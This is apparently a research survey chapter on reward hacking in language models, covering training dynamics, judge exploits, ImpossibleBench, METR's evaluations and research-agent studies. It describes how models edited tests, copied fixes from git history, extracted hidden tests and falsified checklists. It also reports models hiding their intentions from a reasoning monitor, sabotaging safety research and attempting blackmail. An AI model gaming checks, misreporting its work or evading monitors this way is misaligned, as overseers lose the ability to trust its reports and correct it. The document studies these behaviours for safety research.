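Deng and colleagues found cases where a policy that hacked more before training took considerably longer to reach the onset than one that hacked less, so the starting rate of exploits does not alone determine the timing. The same starting policy also reached the onset at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate, and even repeated runs with the same settings differed.

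In the runs with visible examples, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first and programs with openly hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded programs eventually dominated. The three-behaviour model does not predict this because it treats each prompt separately. Hard-coding can work on many problems, whereas a mistake that happens to fit one set of examples may be useless on others.

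The SimHack simulator includes this kind of spread. For every problem, it keeps the probabilities of a right answer, a hack and anything else. It draws a group of attempts, calculates their advantages much as GRPO does and updates the probabilities on all the problems, using influences between problems that it has estimated from real runs. A logit z for one behaviour on one problem starts from the untrained policy and moves by an offset Δ. Leaving out momentum, each update is

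new Δ = Δ + ρ(AΔ + b)

where ρ follows the learning-rate schedule, and A and b depend on the attempts in the current batch. A strengthens or weakens changes that have already occurred, and b adds new ones. The problem with the strongest estimated effect on hacking elsewhere involved colouring a grid. One of the model's programs for it returned fixed numbers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others.

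Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the larger model's median onset under eight settings. The predictions were off by 11.3 per cent on average. For comparison, they used five real runs with each setting to predict the median of five others, which gave an average error of 23.5 per cent. The simulator could do better because five runs are a small sample and onset varies so much. One setting, with a lower learning rate, had an error of exactly zero for both methods, probably because most of its runs never reached the onset and were all recorded as reaching it at the last update. Without that setting, the simulator's average error is 12.9 per cent.

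The onset came earlier with more rollouts per prompt. Deng and colleagues suggest that a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit, which training can then reinforce. In the hard task above, increasing the group from 16 to 64 raises the share of groups with an exploit from 15 to 47 per cent, and the share with a right answer from 0.16 to 0.64 per cent, so exploits are still found far more often. However, runs with 64 rollouts also used four times as many attempts in every update as runs with 16, so an onset that comes after fewer updates may not come after fewer attempts.

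Training on the easiest problems first also led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. This is surprising if easy problems protect against exploits, since the policy got plenty of right answers at the start. Deng and colleagues tentatively suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems later in training, where right answers are too rare to compete with exploits. If they are right, training from hardest to easiest should lead to hacking at least as early, because the hard problems are concentrated at the start. That order was not among the eight settings used for prediction.

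The simulator also helped to choose four problem orders designed to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began on average 96.6 per cent later with these than with four standard orders. Accuracy before hacking began, counting only right answers without hacks, was 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms. All the orders drew on the same pool of problems, so a training set's average difficulty is not enough to predict when hacking will start.

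### Exploits that accompany good answers

A policy can exploit its reward while still doing the intended task. For example, when a language model judges an essay, the policy can write a good essay and also add a phrase that the judge overrates. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied such exploits by giving a judge known flaws. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge found a certain feature in the answer. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format.

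They tried each feature on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. They defined its onset as the first step where both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds. This definition differs from SimHack's, so the step numbers aren't comparable.

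To explain the differences, Wang and colleagues measured whether good answers contained the feature more often than bad ones during the first 60 steps. They used an odds ratio:

(odds of the feature among good answers) / (odds of the feature among bad answers)

If the feature appears in 20 per cent of good answers and 10 per cent of bad ones, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9), or 2.25. A ratio of 1 means that good and bad answers contain it equally often.

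| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Hacking generally began earlier when the feature accompanied good answers, probably because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including a feature that did not make it good. When the feature mostly appears in bad answers, training discourages it because those answers score low.

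With only six cases, other explanations remain possible. The two lowest ratios both come from self-praise, which may spread slowly for some other reason. The two runs that rewarded particular words go slightly against the pattern, since the one with the higher ratio had the later onset. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two settings without hacking, the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time.

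This experiment didn't vary task difficulty, but it shows why difficulty might not always have the same effect. When an attempt can contain a right answer or an exploit but not both, the two compete. When it can contain both, right answers can help the exploit spread, so a policy that often succeeds might learn the exploit sooner than one stuck on a plateau.

The difficulty of the exploit also matters. The fixed format spread slowly even after its onset, taking about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66 per cent of trials, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), making a leaked answer harder to work out also delayed hacking on a fixed set of maths problems, although all the policies eventually learned to use the leak.

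### An experiment that would isolate difficulty

The most direct evidence that difficulty matters comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), which compared training on a hard and an easy problem set with the same loophole. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hard set learned to hack, compared with six of ten on the easy set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. If difficulty had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9 per cent of the time, so the delay is the stronger evidence. The easy set also contained different problems, which may have differed in how readily they led the model to try the exploit.

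A cleaner experiment would make honest work harder without making the exploit harder. Countdown puzzles are well suited to this because adding more numbers makes the arithmetic harder, but replacing the test takes the same edit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses a similar design on trained models. Harder versions generally led to more exploits there, as they did in the games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026). To learn about the onset of exploits, researchers would have to vary the difficulty during training.

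Researchers would first measure how often the untrained policy solves and exploits each set of puzzles. Difficulty can affect the race between solving and exploiting in two ways. It can make right answers rarer, and it can lead the policy to try exploits more often, as when o4-mini cheated after failing to find a solution. To isolate the first effect, researchers could choose easy and hard puzzles that the policy exploits equally often before training. A second comparison, with puzzles chosen for difficulty alone, would include both effects.

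Each condition would also need matching runs in which the model can't edit the test or the puzzle. If the true reward levels off at the same point in those runs, the exploit did not cause the plateau. Another set of runs could keep the hard puzzles and editable files but add hints, such as the first step of a solution. The hints would need to raise the success rate without changing how often the policy initially tries the exploit. If hacking then began later or not at all, the shortage of right answers would be a cause of hacking and not just a sign that it was under way.

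A few runs would not be enough. In the SimHack data, using five runs to predict the median onset of five more with identical settings gave an average error of almost a quarter. The researchers should report onset in both attempts and updates, and count exploits among all attempts, not only those that pass. If onset then came at about the same time on easy and hard puzzles with equal starting rates of exploits, the three-behaviour model would be wrong about the effect of difficulty, at least for this exploit.

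## Reward hacking in today's language models

Training can produce an exploit by rewarding it repeatedly, but a trained model can also come up with one during a single session. The experiments described so far mostly concerned training, where an optimiser climbs the landscape of a faulty objective. After training, the weights no longer change, so the landscape explains the model's behaviour only indirectly.

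Let π_θ(a | q, C) be the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a on task q, given the context C, which is everything the model has read and written so far in the session. Training changes θ. In ordinary use, θ stays fixed while C grows with every step. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) studies the case where C lists the model's earlier attempts and their rewards. The policy can then change from one attempt to the next without any gradient steps.

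### Exploits that training reinforces

Developers often build coding tasks from repairs programmers have made to public software, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains. They copy the project, reset it to its state before the repair and ask the model to fix the fault. The reward comes from hidden tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. Because the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, the policy gradient reinforces a repair the model copied as strongly as one it worked out.

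Models given coding tasks can often find a copy of the finished code. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents on a mixture of tasks, describes models that did this during both training and evaluation. On a task from the web framework Django, the model used a Git command to display the later fix in the project's history, then changed the function and checked the result. In other environments it copied code from a leftover build directory or a parallel source directory. In an example from Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the model installed a published version of the testing tool pytest and searched its source code for a fix.

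Both teams removed the leaks they found. Xiaomi also used a separate "hack agent" to look for more, and repeated the clean-up until that agent found no more successful exploits. This shows that the environments withstood one particular agent, but a more capable model might still find an exploit, as the throwing machine did when it got a stronger motor.

The landscape account predicts that in training of this kind, a reliable exploit should spread once it turns up in the samples, especially if it works on many tasks. It also predicts that improving the optimiser should not help, because the objective is at fault. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) supports the second prediction with simple grid worlds adapted for language models. Reinforcement learning did not correct the failures in these worlds, and the paper suggests that better exploration and credit assignment may not be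 enough.

The SimHack simulator of Deng and colleagues does not represent a model's beliefs or intentions, yet its results support the first prediction. It ranked eight training set-ups by how soon hacking would take over. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the real one, compared with 0.67 for rankings based on five real runs per set-up. Reinforcement and chance therefore seem to account for much of the timing in these runs.

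The geometric evidence is weaker. In the experiments with leaked maths answers, Deng and colleagues found that the main directions in which the weights changed shifted much more during hacking runs than during clean ones. This describes how the weights changed but doesn't explain why training left its earlier direction.

The account also predicts that when developers add a monitor's verdict to the reward, the monitor becomes part of the proxy and models can score by fooling it. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported this in 2025. A monitor that read a coding model's reasoning caught reward hacking far better than one that saw only its actions, but when developers trained models against the monitor, the models learned to hide their intentions.

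### Exploits that appear during use

*COBALT* (2026) distinguishes exploits that training reinforces from ones that appear at run time. In its experiments, models wrote programs and revised them after receiving test results, some of which were wrong. The models could not alter the tests, so a correct program marked as failing could pass only if the model made it worse. Even recent models followed the wrong feedback in many cases.

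Feedback from a language model can have a similar effect. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 personal essays for college applications. One copy of GPT-3.5 graded an essay and gave advice, another copy rewrote it, and the two repeated this five times. Human annotators then graded the essays using the same criteria, without seeing the earlier versions. The scores GPT-3.5 gave rose well above the human scores, which fell at the last rewrite. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

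At least part of the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones arose because the judge's standard shifted as its context grew. A fresh copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. So the gap can't be entirely due to essays drifting towards the judge's blind spots, as answers do when a policy overoptimises a reward model. In landscape terms, the heights changed during the climb. The curves of Gao and colleagues don't cover this case because they are based on a fixed proxy.

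(Alexander Pan and colleagues studied a related problem in 2024. When a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement, the tweets also became more toxic. There the loop damaged something that its objective left out.)

A run-time loop can also lead a model to exploits that ordinary sampling almost never produces. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which a model earned a high reward only if it edited a checklist to make unfinished research look complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When it could see its reward, reflect on how to improve and try again in the same context, it edited the checklist in 2 per cent of sessions. More capable models did so in up to 97 per cent, although they too almost never did it on a first attempt.

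Repeated sampling can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini. With no successes in 10,000 attempts, its true rate is probably below 0.03 per cent, so ten independent attempts would succeed less than 0.3 per cent of the time. Reflection turned a low score into a suggestion about what to try next. Minsky remarked that a different heuristic connection might make a mesa landscape climbable. His remark fits this case because the model's knowledge linked a failed attempt to one that random variation would hardly ever reach.

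Not every edit was a deliberate deception. In some sessions the model tried to finish the remaining research, even though it was too late to do so according to the prompt.

Training can later build what a model discovers in its context into its weights. McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on its own successful attempts over a series of such tasks, then tested it on new ones without reflection. When the training examples had been generated with reflection, the model occasionally overwrote its own reward function in two of three repeats. It never did so after training on attempts made without reflection, but two of those three repeats had stopped early for lack of progress. The comparison is small, and high scores on these tasks required exploits. Still, it shows how search at run time could supply the rare first exploit that training needs.

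### Tests that only an exploit can pass

Exploits are usually hard to count because a program that passes its tests may have solved the task legitimately. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using the contradictory tests mentioned earlier, which are built from the coding benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. The model is instructed to follow the specification, so any pass is an exploit.

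For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues checked that neither the original fix nor an empty one passed the altered tests. Models could read and edit the test files, although the instructions forbade editing them. They had up to ten submissions, with feedback.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others recognised the test inputs and returned the values the tests required, redefined what "equal" meant, or counted calls so that the same input could give two results. OpenAI's models used many methods, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

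Small changes in the prompt's wording greatly changed how often models cheated on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a loose prompt, but only 1 per cent under a stricter prompt that told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The same change lowered the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from over 85 to 33 per cent. Scores on the original, solvable tasks did not differ significantly between prompts. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54 to 66 per cent.

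The weights were the same under every prompt, so a model's rate of exploits depends on the prompt as well as the weights. A training landscape could in principle produce a policy that reacts to wording in this way, but nobody could have read the figures 92 and 1 from a reward curve.

These tasks are also the limiting case of a plateau, because honest work cannot raise the score. Allowing more submissions raised the average cheating rate across all models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks only from 33 to 38 per cent. The increase should have been much sharper if repeated failure were the main cause of cheating. However, the models could read the contradictory tests from the start and might have recognised the problem before failing.

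Letting the model flag the task for a human and stop made more difference. This cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks.

### Newer models and longer tasks

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model exploited the tasks often enough to make the measurement unreliable. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted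 source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

None of these treatments recovers what the model could have done honestly. Counting an exploit as a failure assumes that the model would otherwise have failed, which may be wrong if it took a short cut on a task it could solve. Leaving out the exploits removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR regarded none of the figures as robust and noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. (OpenAI had the right to review the post, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.)

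In August 2026, METR reported that agents in another evaluation had attacked an outside company, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often exploits occur in research tasks by giving 17 models one session on each of 38 tasks. The prompts asked for a result above a threshold and neither encouraged nor forbade exploits. A language model read the full record of each session, with help from automatic checks for actions such as opening a file of test answers. It found 105 exploits, including at least three by each of the 17 models.

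The rate of exploits was 30.5 per cent on open-ended research tasks, such as training a classifier or writing up an experiment, and 2.9 per cent on narrower programming tasks, such as speeding up an encryption routine. General ability explained little of the variation. Across 16 models, the rank correlation between a general benchmark index and the rate of exploits was 0.11.

The difference between task types fits the idea that exploits prevail when honest success is rare, but it isn't a clean test because the tasks also differed in how easy they were to exploit. In one research task, the agent had to build an evaluation of a model and report a score of at least 0.75, although an honest evaluation gave about 0.5. The supplied files included a prompt that leaked answers, and the scorer accepted whatever result the agent reported. Honest success was therefore unlikely and the exploit was easy.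 Many of the programming tasks took more skill to exploit. For example, one exploit involved storing results during an untimed warm-up and replaying them when the clock started.

Huang and colleagues also examined when exploits began within a session. In 51 records where they could identify the first sign of an exploit, it came at a median of 71 per cent of the way through. They linked 27 of these exploits to something the agent had just seen, such as exposed answers, and 24 to its own reasoning. Agents may start late because they turn to exploits after honest work fails, or because they need time to discover the weakness. Onset within a session is a different event from onset in training, which concerns changes in weights over many updates.

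### From hacked tests to other misbehaviour

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. It is not obvious why reinforcing cheating on coding tests would lead to these other behaviours. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable.

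Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems that had incorrect tests, and hinted in the prompt at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They measured misbehaviour in simulated conversations and office scenarios, including one where the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

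Misbehaviour rose as hacking became common, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack. With an inoculation prompt, the model still hacked but scored about the same on misbehaviour as models that had never learned to hack. However, a replication at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from the prompt on the models it tested.

A simple model shows how a prompt could limit the spread of a behaviour without changing how much reward the behaviour earns. Suppose the log-odds of the behaviour are g + kc under the training prompt and g elsewhere. Training adjusts g and c, and k measures how strongly the network responds to the prompt. The policy gradient changes c by k times as much as g. The prompt-specific part of the log-odds, kc, therefore grows k² times as fast as the general part, g, which receives 1/(1 + k²) of the total increase.

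Suppose the behaviour starts at 1 per cent everywhere and training raises it to 99 per cent under the prompt, an increase of 9.2 in the log-odds. If k = 1, half of this increase is general, and the behaviour reaches 50 per cent elsewhere. If k = 3, only a tenth is general, and the behaviour reaches about 2.5 per cent elsewhere. The final training reward is the same in both cases.

In the Countdown experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, which came close to the second case, the hacking rate was near 100 per cent under a special training instruction and almost zero after the instruction was removed. Optimisation theory can describe this outcome once k is known, but k depends on what the network has already learned. The model also uses one parameter for all misbehaviour, without explaining why cheating on tests and framing a colleague should share it.

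Jose and Stastny suggest that models learn during pretraining to associate reward hacking with wider misconduct, so that reinforcing one strengthens the other. To try to break this association in advance, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as helpful to developers. Afterwards it described hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to hack, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in runs without the documents.

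Training documents could create a new association, however. A model trained on texts that linked reward hackers with judging actions by their consequences made more of these judgements on ethical questions after it learned to hack. Without those texts, learning to hack made no meaningful difference to how often the model judged this way. All of these experiments used one model and one training environment, so it is unknown how far an existing association resists change in other models or environments.

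In the runs with documents about helpful hacking, misbehaviour levelled off once nearly every attempt was a hack, which left GRPO with almost no differences in reward to learn from. This levelling off closely fits the landscape account.

Reward hacking also carries over unevenly to different kinds of task. Khursheed and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded hacking. Its hacking rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, but only slightly on impossible SWE-bench tasks and on single-turn tasks whose prompts include an exploitable scoring rule.

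They also tested models that had first learned a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. These models still learned to hack on the coding tasks, even when training continued to reward following the rules. On the single-turn tasks, which were unlike the tasks where hacking earned reward, they continued to hack less than gpt-oss-20b, so the earlier training still had an effect there.

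### Imitation and inference

A rival explanation is that models learn to hack from their training data. Pretraining text describes many ways to cheat, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on models that work through a command line, warns that exploits can also contaminate the worked examples used in supervised training. The Countdown experiments showed that a small share of such examples can be enough to lead to hacking. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, documents about hacking also made it start sooner, and nearly every run that used them was hacking after 10 to 15 updates.

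This is compatible with the landscape account if imitation makes an exploit likely enough to appear in the samples and reinforcement then makes it more common. The two explanations differ more sharply within a single context. Showing a model several exploits with low rewards should make it exploit more if models mainly imitate the attempts they see in context, as the title of *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* claims, and less if they mainly respond to the rewards.

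The first edited checklist in a session can't be an imitation of earlier attempts, because the context contained no exploit to copy. The model might have drawn on its training data, or it might have inferred from the low score what the grader would reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that such models can reason about how they are evaluated, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol do this. The effect of wording in ImpossibleBench also makes sense if models infer from the instructions which result the user will accept.

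A model's written reasoning can mislead readers about why it acted. Khursheed and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests disguised as maths problems. By the end of training, models that had learned the written rules gave harmful answers about as often as gpt-oss-20b. In 92 per cent of these cases they argued in their reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. Similar rewards had produced similar behaviour with very different explanations, so a model's argument for breaking a rule need not be what caused it to break the rule. Actions are ambiguous too. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* notes that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak model may trigger a flaw by accident.

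Changing only what a model believes about its grader gives better evidence. Højmark and colleagues did this with invented documents. After training to reward-hack, one model followed the grader's supposed preferences much more closely, but a second model changed far less. Reinforcement may therefore partly explain why models infer what their graders check, since a model that gets more reward by doing this will learn to do it more often. The landscape account would then explain why the skill grew, but we would still need to know what the model believes about a new grader to predict which exploit it finds.
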